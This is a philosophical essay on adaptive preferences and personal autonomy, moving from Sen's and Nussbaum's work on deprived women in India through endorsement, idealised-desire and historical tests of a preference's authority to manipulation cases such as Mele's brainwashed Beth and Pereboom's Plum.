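Sen examined whether Indian families treated girls and women worse than boys and men by comparing death rates, illness, undernourishment and the use of medical services. These measures do not depend on whether people say they are content. Girls and women died at higher rates in most age groups, and rural girls showed more signs of undernourishment than boys in the same village, sometimes in the same family.

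Someone still has to decide how much each functioning counts. Sen argues that exact weights are often unnecessary. If one life is better in some valued respect and worse in none, it is better overall. When a change brings both gains and losses, it may be enough to agree on a range of weights. Suppose a move to the city raises a woman's nourishment by 2 points and lowers her social standing by 1. If nourishment has weight w and standing has weight 1 − w, the net change is 2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1, which is positive whenever w is greater than one third. People who disagree about w but all place it between 0.4 and 0.7 can agree that the move makes her better off.

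Unlike Sen, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a fixed list of the capabilities that count. Her ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. In *Women and Human Development*, she argues that governments should secure these for everyone, including people who do not ask for them, and she tests the idea against the cases of women she met in India.

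Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, and she did not know that it violated her rights. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not complain, because she knew this was how things were. She also supported the children and did all the housework while her husband spent his earnings on himself, and she did not see this as wrong. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government awareness programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished.

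Nussbaum thinks a theory that gives all existing preferences equal weight provides no grounds for criticising any of these situations. On such a theory, if Jayamma accepts her wage, it should stay as it is. The opposite view, that what people want is irrelevant to what is good for them, ignores what women have learned from their own lives. Nussbaum takes a position between the two. She derives her list from an independent argument about what a human life requires, and treats informed desires as limited further support for it. She says the women in Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes the programme made and would not choose to go back.

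The women had lived under both the old and the new conditions, so their refusal to go back is much better evidence than the opinion of someone who has known only one way of life. But if people come to like whatever conditions they live in, the women would have endorsed any new conditions. Elster's sign of learning was that a preference survives a return to the old conditions. Nobody sent these women back, so their refusal is weaker evidence than that.

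### Deformed desires

Feminist philosophers such as Ann Cudd and Anita Superson trace what they call "deformed desires" specifically to oppression. An oppressive arrangement, unlike a drought, can last longer because the people it harms have come to want their place in it. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Cudd writes that "the oppressed come to desire that which is oppressive to them" and turn away from goods they would otherwise want.

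The encyclopedia illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Paul Benson. An eighteen-year-old student does well in her studies, has many friends and leads an active life, but regularly feels bad about herself because she does not have the right look. She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. On one analysis, she has absorbed the fashion industry's norm that a woman's worth depends on her appearance, and would otherwise want fewer beauty treatments.

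Satisfying her desire may harm her because each treatment confirms the standard by which she keeps judging herself inadequate. It may also harm other women, because as more students go to such lengths, a student who doesn't will stand out more and have more reason to start. Accepting low wages can harm other women in a similar way. If most women at a kiln accept less than the men, the owner has little reason to offer more to the next woman who asks. Women's willing participation in sexist practices can also make those practices seem beyond criticism, as Martin (2024) notes in *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy*.

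Better information might not remove such desires. The student may know exactly how the fashion industry makes its money and still feel ugly, so counting only informed preferences may help no more with her than it did with the man on the bus.

Feminist writers on rational choice, including Superson, have tended to assume that deformed desires are incompatible with autonomous choice, or that they arise only where a person's autonomy is already damaged. Harm to the group does not depend on deformed desires. A woman who accepts a low wage to feed her three children is not acting on a deformed desire, but she may weaken her colleagues' position as much as a woman who accepts it because she thinks she deserves no better.

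### Khader's definition

Serene Khader separates whether a preference is bad for someone from whether it is autonomous. In the definition that Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, she formed it under conditions not conducive to her basic flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it under conducive conditions. Khader calls such preferences "inappropriately adaptive" to distinguish them from the ordinary adjustments everybody makes.

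The definition gives plausible results in cases that troubled Elster and his critics. The injured pianist has adapted, but composing is consistent with her basic flourishing, so her new preference is unobjectionable. The political prisoner's preference probably meets all three conditions. The case of the retired man who has come to like staying at home is less clear, because it depends on how much company a person needs to flourish and whether one outing a week provides it.

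Khader accepts some vagueness of this kind. She relies on an idea of basic flourishing rather than a fuller account of the good life because people in different cultures agree more about the basics. Most people everywhere would count hunger as a harm, but they disagree about how much of life should go to prayer or a career. A narrower idea imposes less on people but also settles fewer cases. Benson's student eats well, has friends and gets good marks, so it isn't obvious that her beauty treatments are inconsistent with her basic flourishing.

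Khader also warns development practitioners about three mistakes. They may blame a person's psychology for what is really a lack of options, overlook that she is giving up one part of her well-being to protect another, or fail to recognise flourishing in a form unfamiliar to their own culture or class. A practitioner who suspects that a group has inappropriately adaptive preferences should therefore first talk with its members to understand how the preferences affect their basic flourishing. If the suspicion remains, the practitioner should discuss it with them and work with them on a strategy for change.

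### The best of bad options

Khader's second warning is the basis of a more general objection, that in many supposed cases of adaptation people may be choosing sensibly among bad options. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion at home and veil in public. They say that this limits their education and mobility and makes them dependent on men, but also that it signifies modesty and gives them a higher standing than other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy", since they know the drawbacks and the benefits and have struck a bargain.

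The philosopher Harriet Baber makes a similar argument against Nussbaum. She denies that the women in Nussbaum's examples prefer their conditions to better ones. She thinks they are badly off because they are not living the lives they would choose if they had other options and knew about them. Her argument also defends the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, which can explain what is wrong with Jayamma's life without a list of capabilities, because Jayamma would rather have equal pay and doesn't get it.

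Vasanti's situation shows how hard it is to tell the two readings apart. Suppose she can stay or leave with nothing, but cannot leave for paid work and a safe home.

| | Her ranking, best first | What she does now | What she does if a safe exit appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of bad options | safe exit, stay, leave with nothing | stays | leaves |
| Adapted preference | stay, safe exit, leave with nothing | stays | stays, at least at first |

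Her present behaviour is the same in both rows. It is good evidence that she prefers staying to destitution, but no evidence of how she ranks the safe exit, which she has never been offered.

The test in the last column does not separate the cases cleanly. Elster thought that adapted wants tend to come back when the options do, so a woman with sour grapes in his sense might also leave soon after a safe exit appeared. The long habituation that Sen and Nussbaum describe should yield more slowly. A woman who has always wanted to leave might also turn down the offer because she doubts that the job is real or fears that her husband will find her. Useful evidence includes whether she asked about alternatives before anyone offered them, and whether the offer alone was enough for her to leave or her outlook had to change first.

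Not all of Nussbaum's cases are clearly adaptive preferences. Vasanti eventually left her husband, and now helps other battered women report their cases. Nussbaum remarks that Vasanti was most accepting of the abuse before his vasectomy, when she thought she might still have children. That sounds like a reason for staying that later disappeared. Nussbaum herself hesitates over whether "preference" is the right word for putting up with abuse. It is also difficult to imagine Jayamma refusing equal pay. She saw no point in protesting, which is different from preferring the lower wage.

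The trade-off reading fits the women in Andhra Pradesh badly. After the programme they began to keep flies off their food and wash more often, and they petitioned the local government for clean water, which they still lacked. Keeping flies off food takes little money or effort, so they had probably been able to do it all along. Their beliefs and expectations had changed more than their options had. Part of the change came from information about health, but part of it may have come from hope. Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor in Ahmedabad who made videos with an association of self-employed women, said in 1992 that poor women who see others like themselves working as health workers conclude that they could learn to do it too. Sen's idea that deprivation takes away the courage to want things explains this better than either row of the table.

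Some imagined cases are designed to rule out the trade-off reading. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a deferential wife who counts her own interests as less important than her husband's and does not defer to him in exchange for anything. The example does not show how common such people are. Tania Burchardt studied people born in Britain in 1970 and found that earlier deprivation strongly influenced whether those who could stay in full-time education at sixteen did so. Robeyns takes this as evidence of adaptation. But a teenager from a poor family may leave school because the household needs a wage, which would make the choice a trade-off. David Clark, reviewing work in development studies, found only limited support for the claim that adaptation is widespread.

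The two readings have different practical consequences. If women are making the best of bad options, the first step is to improve those options, and taking away the one they have chosen is a serious mistake. Closing the kiln would leave Jayamma with nothing. If the women's preferences have adapted, better options may not be enough, because some women will not see them as meant for people like themselves.

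### Who decides?

Nussbaum reports that critics ask what right feminists like her have to tell real women what is good for them. Martin describes a similar worry among philosophers who define autonomy without reference to what a person chooses. They think that standards that judge the content of choices impose a conception of the good, dismiss women who embrace traditional roles, and can be used to justify coercion. For this reason, Narayan would treat a choice as autonomous if the person is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments and nobody has literally coerced her. She sets this low bar partly to limit when a state may interfere.

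Sen replies that paternalism means rejecting a person's own evaluation of her life, which is distinct from her happiness or her desires. A woman who has stopped longing for an education may still judge that she would be better off with one, and a government that builds a school then agrees with her. This is a good reply for people who are resigned, but it doesn't help with Jayamma, who saw nothing wrong with how money and work were divided at home.

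Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should aim at capabilities and leave people free not to use them. A state that makes sure everyone has enough to eat does not stop anyone from fasting. She adds that tradition and intimidation can weaken people's wish for basic liberties, so criticising existing desires may serve democracy better than refusing to criticise them. However, Robeyns points out that a person may have access to a capability and still believe that it is not available to her, or that she should not choose it. A policy that secures access and then respects whatever she does will treat a choice based on that belief as free, so the more strictly Nussbaum keeps to her reply, the less her approach can do about adaptation itself.

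Khader's approach goes further, because the practitioner raises the subject. It is also gentler than it might seem. Khader holds that an inappropriately adaptive preference is compatible with autonomy, so showing that a preference is bad for a woman does not entitle anyone to override it. If the woman discusses the matter fully and still disagrees, that does not make her preference acceptable under Khader's definition, because none of its conditions depends on what she thinks after the discussion. The practitioner may still believe that she is wrong, but has no more right to force a change than before the conversation.

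## Approval on reflection as the test

Khader's practitioner judges a woman's preference by a standard of flourishing that she may not share. Many philosophers would rather use the woman's own standard. The endorsement test does this by asking whether she approves of the preference on reflection, and so it discounts the many wants that people would be glad to lose.

### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt worked out the structure behind this test in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire for a thing or an action, such as smoking a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to lack, a first-order desire. Frankfurt was mainly interested in a narrower class, second-order volitions, which Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes as desires about which first-order desire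 should move us to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving for the drug so that she can understand them better, but doesn't want to act on it.

Three addicts can crave the same drug and take it equally often but have different attitudes to the craving. The unwilling addict also wants to stop, and he wants to act on that desire. When he acts on the craving instead, he can sensibly say that something other than himself made him take the drug. The wanton, Frankfurt's term for someone with no second-order volitions, may have the same conflicting desires but does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his craving and, according to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever it took to get it back if he lost it.

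On an endorsement test, the willing addict's preference for the drug has authority, but the unwilling addict's does not. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict lacks a free will, since he would crave the drug whether or not he wanted to, but still takes it of his own free will. So a person can endorse a desire that they couldn't get rid of. The man on the bus may not have been able to help coming to like his afternoons at home, but he passes the test if he is content to like them.

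Gerald Dworkin turned this structure into an account of autonomy. Colburn quotes his definition of autonomy as "a second-order capacity of persons to reflect critically upon their first-order preferences", together with the capacity to accept those preferences or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* connects the account with paternalism. Others should respect a decision that fits the values a person consciously holds, even if they would have decided differently, but they may have less reason to respect one made against the person's own better judgement. The account doesn't restrict what higher-order desires are for or where they come from, so a soldier who wants to be the sort of man who follows orders can be as autonomous as an anarchist.

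### The regress

Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want one. The second desire is about the first, but it is not obvious why that should give it more authority. If a desire gets its authority from a higher-order desire in its favor, that higher-order desire needs another in its favor, and so on without end. If the series stops, the last desire has no such support, and it is unclear how it can give the others an authority it lacks.

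In 1971 Frankfurt held that a person can end the series of higher-order desires with a "decisive commitment" to one of their first-order desires. Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that this is arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to go any higher. Frankfurt's later answer, which Peeters sets out, compares reflection to arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice and gets 274 both times could go on checking for ever. If she stops because she has no doubts and expects the same result again, she might be wrong, but her decision to stop is not arbitrary. In the same way, someone who reflects on a desire, finds no conflict and expects to find none has a good reason to stop reflecting.

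This explains well why people may stop reflecting, but it explains less well why the desire they stop at has authority. Repeating a sum is reassuring because there is a correct total and a slip in the first attempt will probably not recur in the second. But someone who believes that 7 × 8 is 54 will get the same wrong total every time, without any doubts. A person who repeatedly reflects on her wants, using the outlook that produced them, may likewise repeat the same mistake without doubting it.

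In 1992 Frankfurt changed his answer again, holding that a person identifies with a desire when they are satisfied with it, which means only that they have no tendency to change their condition. Satisfaction needs no further decision or approving attitude, so no regress can start. Peeters, drawing partly on the philosopher David Velleman, objects that such satisfaction may come from resignation or depression. Frankfurt seems ready to accept at least some of these cases. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (2005), he writes that people can make a desire their own by consenting to it "in weary resignation". That description fits the political prisoner who has worked for years to stop wanting to see his children.

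### Values instead of desires

Watson thought that a desire's authority depends on the person's values, meaning their judgements about what is good or worth doing, and not on their desires about their desires, as Frankfurt held. People can desire things they don't value. One of Watson's examples is a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The urge has no authority because the player sees nothing good in acting on it, whether or not he has any desire about the urge. Watson argued that when people deliberate, they usually ask which course of action is best, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by. A smoker's wish to lose her craving normally follows from her belief that smoking is bad for her, and would probably disappear if she dropped that belief.

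Frankfurt's best reply is that judging something valuable differs from caring about it. I can agree that learning Latin is worthwhile and still reasonably have no interest in it, because it has no place in my life. Something I think less valuable may matter much more to me. He says that children are usually valuable to their parents because their parents love them, not loved because their parents have noticed that they are exceptionally valuable. Watson accepted a similar point in 1987, when he described his earlier account as too rationalistic.

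Whether Frankfurt or Watson is right about deliberation, replacing desires with values does little to resolve the cases that make adaptation troubling. Jayamma, the brick worker in Nussbaum's example, saw nothing wrong with doing all the housework while her husband spent his wages on himself. She was prepared to do what she judged right, so there is nothing wrong with her preferences on either account.

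### The wife who does not want to wash the dishes

Friedman's obedient wife is a harder case for Dworkin because her desires conflict. She has a strong first-order desire not to wash the dishes and a strong higher-order desire to be rid of such disobedient desires. As Colburn reads Dworkin, she would be autonomous if she overrode her reluctance and washed them. Friedman thinks she might be more autonomous if she instead left the dishes in the sink and reconsidered her ideal of obedience. Her reluctance may be the one part of her outlook that her upbringing did not shape.

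The wife, like the unwilling addict, has a strong desire she would like to be without. Yet most people side with the addict's higher-order desire and the wife's lower-order one, so this shared structure alone cannot determine which desire has authority.

Dworkin could point out that his definition requires critical reflection. If the wife has never questioned the ideal of obedience, wanting to live up to it is not yet approval in his sense, whereas the addict can probably say exactly what the drug has done to him. But this reply doesn't cover a wife who has thought about the ideal for years and kept it.

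Friedman's solution, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, is to drop the ranking of desires. Desires of different orders should fit together, and any of them may have to give way. The wife's reluctance can then count as evidence against the ideal. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people do not fully approve of everything that is authentically theirs. A man may wish he cared less about winning and still be competitive. The hierarchy makes this puzzling, but Friedman's solution explains it. However, the wife can also make her desires fit together by training herself out of the reluctance, which is probably easier when her husband expects clean plates.

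### Wholehearted because oppressed

Suppose she takes the easier way, and twenty years later she no longer minds the dishes. She takes pride in the kitchen, is glad her resentment has gone, and wants nothing else. Frankfurt calls a person in this state wholehearted. She does what she wants, her motives are the ones she wants to have, and no higher-order desire conflicts with them. In his 2004 lectures, he says that such a person has "all the freedom for which finite creatures can reasonably hope".

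The younger woman was conflicted, so one could doubt whether her obedience expressed what she really wanted. The older woman's obedience raises no such doubt, although all that has happened in between is more of the same pressure. By this test, then, preferences have more authority when oppression succeeds completely than when it succeeds only partly.

Frankfurt accepts this. He writes that what matters is a person's present effort to manage herself, "and not the story of how we came to be in the situation". He thinks causes entirely outside our control could produce a will in perfect harmony, and that the harmony would be no less real. He has a serious reason, since nobody chooses their starting point. If an origin outside one's control disqualified a desire, it would also disqualify the pianist's love of music, which may have begun with a piano in her parents' house.

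Frankfurt asks whether a person's will is free and whether she takes responsibility for it. One can therefore agree that the older woman's deference is truly hers and still think it is bad for her. Her wholeheartedness gives others a strong reason not to force her out of the kitchen, but little evidence that she is best off there, because the pressure might have made her just as content whether or not she was.

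The standard also has an odd effect on people who resist. Edwina Barvosa-Carter, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regards ambivalence as an inescapable part of many decisions, particularly for mixed-race people who have inherited conflicting values and traditions. Marina Oshana makes a similar point about life in a racist society. A woman who has absorbed some of that society's expectations and rejects others may well be divided for good reasons. If wholeheartedness is the mark of a free will, she is less free than someone who has accepted them all.

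### Approval under better conditions

Many theorists of welfare try to correct flawed approval by idealising it. The economist John Harsanyi asked, much as Arneson does, what a person would prefer if they were well informed, careful and in the right state of mind. The philosopher Richard Brandt counted desires as rational if they survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind at the right moments.

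Peter Railton adds a step by asking what the person, if "fully and vividly informed" and free of errors in reasoning, would want their actual self to want. He describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The extra step matters because the two selves need different things. For example, the informed Lonnie doesn't need a doctor's advice but would want the actual Lonnie to seek it.

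Correcting desires in this way often looks like clear progress. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged, then learning that he is the defence attorney, not the accused. Information can also add preferences, as Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet eating it would benefit them if they would love it once they tried it. The idealised test therefore suits cases of deprivation better than simple approval does. A woman who has never known a home without violence may not long for one, but she would presumably want one if she knew what it was like.

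Enoch objected in 2005 that people who think desires determine what is good for us have no justification for idealising those desires. Changing the battery in a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, it is hard to see what correcting them could improve, unless the theorist already has a view about what she ought to want.

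Sobel answers with the example of an ice cream tasting. A careful experimenter lets people cleanse their palates between samples, so that they react to the ice cream and not to lingering toothpaste. The experimenter doesn't have to assume that one flavour is the right answer. Information likewise makes a desire a response to the option as it really is. This is a convincing reason to correct for ignorance, but it gives no reason to correct the desire of the wife in the kitchen, who already knows very well what the dishes involve.

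### Rosati's objection

Learning what pineapple tastes like barely changes a person, but learning what a whole way of life is like may change them substantially. Rosati (1995) starts from this point in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. She considers choices between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in the arts and a life in business. Whichever life we choose, we will come to value some of the things in it, so the choice changes us. Rosati calls the imaginary informed self an Ideal Advisor and gives two arguments against granting it authority, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her article.

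The first is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and the adviser may care about other things. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathise with her friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. If the woman herself has no empathy, what the adviser wants may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with chocolate. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisers wanted for them.

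Even if they would care, it is unclear whose approval this is. If the wife's adviser had a full and vivid grasp of an independent life, she might find the thought of going back to obedience unbearable and want the wife to leave. We may well think the adviser is right. But the wife can reply that the adviser has become a different sort of woman and reacts this way as a result. If we still side with the adviser, we may be relying on our own view that independence is better, which is the outside standard the test was supposed to do without.

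Rosati's second argument is that nobody could be such an adviser. Comparing liquorice with peach ice cream is easy because your tastes stay the same whichever you eat. Comparing a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness is harder, because normal people can fully appreciate each life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either.

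Suppose we try to give someone a standpoint from which to compare a sympathetic life with an obtuse one. She could live the sympathetic life first and then the obtuse one, but she would live the second with memories of the first, which an obtuse person doesn't have. We could erase her memory in between and restore both sets of memories at the end. She would then remember both finding other people's feelings tedious and being deeply moved by them. Which life she preferred would depend on how sympathetic she was at that moment, which neither life determines.

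Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also thinks she has refuted only the demand for full information. A theory could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers her further complaint that the account ties people to their current motives and so prevents them from asking what kind of person to be. He counts a person's ideals among her motives, so an informed self can draw on them too.

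These repairs are reasonable for most choices. But a person's circumstances affect what she can know and what information she can get. If nobody taught a woman to read and she has never met anyone who lives differently, her preferences under ordinary optimal conditions will be close to the ones she has now. Limiting the information keeps the adviser recognisably the same person, but it also preserves much of the effect of the deprivation.

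### Approval that somebody produced

An endorsement test still has the advantage of leaving people free to live in ways that others find strange or unattractive. The Sufi Pirzadi women whom Narayan describes know what they lose and gain through seclusion, and anyone who treats their considered view as decisive doesn't have to work out whether veiling is compatible with a good life. The philosopher Donald Bruckner relies on this kind of approval when he defends some adaptive preferences. Asking for a person's reflective view also shows her respect, because it treats her as someone with reasons rather than as the product of her circumstances.

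Approval on reflection is a problematic test when someone has interfered with the reflection itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hypnotist who tampers with a person's second-order desires. If he gives a woman a wish to serve him and a wish to have that wish, she approves of serving him, perhaps wholeheartedly. More information need not change her approval, because he may have given her no false beliefs. She could even know about the hypnosis and be grateful for it. Another woman might have developed the same desires, at every level, over many years of friendship. If there is a reason to treat the two women differently, it must lie in how they acquired their desires, which is why John Christman makes the history of a desire part of the test.

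## The history of a preference and manipulated agents

Ann is a philosopher who works extraordinarily hard. Over many years she came to care about philosophy more than almost anything else, and she trained herself to live that way. Beth is just as talented but likes to have her evenings free. Their dean wants more articles from Beth, so he hires brainwashers to study Ann's mind. One night, without Beth's knowledge, they erase the values that compete with her work and implant a copy of Ann's. Beth wakes up eager to get to her desk. When she reflects on her new priorities, she approves of them as wholeheartedly as Ann approves of hers.

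The philosopher Alfred Mele introduced this pair in his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. An endorsement test gives the same result for Ann and Beth, as it does for the hypnotised woman and the old friend, yet it is natural to think that only Ann's industriousness is her own.

### Bypassing a person's control

*Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) sets out the condition that Mele draws from such cases. A value is not autonomously a person's own if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities to control her mental life and, as a result, she is practically unable to shed it. These capacities include the ability to assess and revise her values, and to identify with them after informed reflection. She is practically unable to shed a value if her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions in which she could lose it, and those conditions won't arise on their own.

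The condition needs both parts. A devoted father may be unable to stop valuing his children's welfare, but that value is still his own because he developed it over years of looking after them. And if Beth could easily drop her new priorities, keeping them would be her own doing, however she acquired them.

Mele allows two exceptions. Bypassing does no harm if the person arranged it herself, as Beth would have if she had paid the brainwashers. It also does no harm if she has, or once had, other attitudes that support the new value, for instance if Beth had wanted for years to work harder and kept failing. Those supporting attitudes must not be unsheddable products of uninvited bypassing. Otherwise the brainwashers could meet the condition by also implanting a wish to be industrious.

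The condition separates Ann from Beth, but it helps less with gradual changes. Nobody tampered with the mind of the man on the bus. It is hard to say whether two years of staying at home bypassed his capacity to reflect on what he wanted, or he had the capacity all along and didn't use it.

### Christman's two versions

Christman's historical test (1991) depends on the person's own attitude to how her desire developed. Mele (1993) quotes its conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. A man who picks up a love of jazz from his flatmate without noticing would pass, because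 he wouldn't have minded. Beth fails, because the old Beth would have fought the brainwashers if she had woken up.

Mele objected with the case of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict to study addiction from the inside. She later realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and decides to end it, but by now she can't get rid of the craving. She approved of every step by which it developed, so Christman's conditions count the craving as autonomous for as long as she has it. This is hard to accept, because she rationally wants to lose the craving and can't.

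The 1991 test can also be too strict. A woman may think her parents raised her too restrictively, and would have resisted if she had understood what they were doing, but still be glad of the self-discipline she gained. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman concedes that his original formulation was limited and focuses on the person's attitude to the trait, given its history. A person lacks autonomy with respect to a trait if learning how she acquired it would alienate her from it, so that she would feel constrained by it and want to repudiate it. Christman's example is a revolutionary who remains devoted to the cause only because she has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, it is not autonomous.

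Christman adds two conditions. The person must be able to change any trait that alienates her, which Alice can't do. The imagined reflection must also be free of influences that guarantee its outcome, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that didn't allow questions.

The revised test handles Alice and the strict upbringing well, but it works less well for Beth. The Beth who now learns of the dean's scheme loves her work. She may be furious with the dean but grateful for the result, just as the woman with the strict parents is. Weimer objects for this reason that a person's present state of mind determines how she would react to her history, so the revised test will struggle to distinguish Ann from Beth. Christman could reply that the implanted values distort Beth's reflection. But the brainwashers left her reasoning intact, and if she approves of her new life because she cares so much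 about philosophy, Ann approves of hers for the same reason.

| | Mele's condition | Christman, 1991 | Christman, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | allows | allows | allows |
| Beth | excludes | excludes | probably allows |
| Alice, once she wants to stop | allows | allows | excludes |
| Strict upbringing, content with the result | unclear | excludes | allows |

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, finds the revised test too weak for a different reason. The test excludes only alienation so deep that a person cannot present a minimally settled sense of herself to others. Many people are at odds with some part of themselves without being this alienated, and the test counts them all as autonomous.

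The table shows that Mele's condition does not exclude Alice's craving either, because she brought it on herself. Weimer therefore adds a requirement about the present. A person must be able to recognise when new evidence gives her reason to reconsider a value, and to act on her conclusion. She need not be able to drop her values at will. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other than stand by his beliefs, yet they may well have been his own. Weimer would doubt this only if Luther had been unable to take in, for example, reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on.

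### Taking responsibility

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) developed a historical account of when a person is morally responsible for an action, meaning that she can deserve praise or blame for it. They hold that the action must come from a mechanism, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which requires her to see herself as someone whose choices have effects in the world and as a fair target for reactions such as gratitude and resentment. She must also base these beliefs on evidence in an appropriate way. Children normally learn to see themselves like this because other people praise and scold them for what they do.

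Beth took responsibility for her deliberation long ago, and she still deliberates. If she is using the same mechanism with new values, she owns it and is responsible for what she does. If the implanted values make it a new mechanism, she has not yet taken responsibility for it. Fischer and Ravizza favour the second answer, but they have no general rule for telling mechanisms apart. Even if the mechanism is new, she could presumably make it her own within a few months by accepting credit when colleagues congratulated her on her articles.

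Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, questions whether it matters where a person's beliefs about herself come from. His example is Phil, a kind man who has concluded on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons give him the belief that he does deserve them. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and this time thinks he deserves some credit. His new belief does not come from his experience of acting and seeing the results, but few people would say he therefore deserves no credit.

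### Blame and authority

Much of the literature on manipulated agents concerns responsibility, which is separate from the authority of preferences. Suppose Beth's new values lead her to miss her sister's wedding for a conference deadline. Responsibility concerns whether her sister may fairly resent this, while authority concerns whether Beth's wish to work through the weekend shows what is good for her and whether others must respect it. A five-year-old deserves little blame for what he does, but his uncle should still stop tickling him when the boy asks. A woman brought up to obey her husband might deserve blame for beating a servant on his orders, even if her wish to obey is weak evidence of what is good for her.

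Beth's new preference may also have one kind of authority and lack another. It is poor evidence of her good, because the brainwashers chose it to suit the dean, but it may still deserve protection. If her old friends had her brainwashed back while she begged them not to, they would be using the dean's method against her open refusal, which the dean did not face.

Whether a preference is protected may also depend on who wants to rely on it. If the dean offers Beth more work and she gladly accepts, he can hardly defend himself by saying she agreed, since he caused her to agree. But a publisher who signs her up for a book without knowing about the brainwashing doesn't seem to wrong her. A test that only sorts preferences into authoritative and not authoritative would miss this difference.

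### Four ways to make a murderer

Frankfurt holds that the causes of a wholehearted will don't matter, and in a passage that Mele quotes, he extends this view to moral responsibility. He accepts that a manipulator could give someone a new character and that the person would be responsible for acting on it.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for a different conclusion, that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. He describes four versions of a man called Plum, who kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In each version Plum acts on desires he endorses, responds to reasons, and can understand moral considerations.

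- In Case 1, neuroscientists directly control the process in Plum's brain that leads him to reason selfishly and kill White.
- In Case 2, neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and this leads him to kill White.
- In Case 3, Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it.
- In Case 4, Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world.

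Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what Plum does.

One reply is to find a relevant difference between the cases. Mele points out that determinism may not be why we excuse Plum in the early ones. Suppose the neuroscientists' equipment had a small chance of failing and leaving Plum incapacitated. Nothing would then have determined that he would kill White, but we would be no more inclined to blame him. This suggests that we excuse him because of the manipulation, which is absent from Case 4.

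Those who believe that history matters may find this difference harder to identify than it seems. Mele's strongest claims about responsibility concern people with long-standing values of their own, which manipulators suddenly replace. The neuroscientists in Case 2 don't replace Plum's values, because he never had any others. His situation is closer to a bad upbringing than to Beth's overnight brainwashing.

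Michael McKenna instead accepts that the cases are alike and recommends starting with Case 4. Whether an ordinary person in a deterministic world deserves blame is the question in dispute, so someone who is undecided about it should start with no verdict about Case 4. If there is no relevant difference between the cases, that person should also be undecided about whether Plum is blameless in Case 1. McKenna need not prove that Plum is responsible, only that Pereboom has not shown that he isn't. But he must take seriously the idea that a man under the neuroscientists' control could deserve blame, which many people find incredible.

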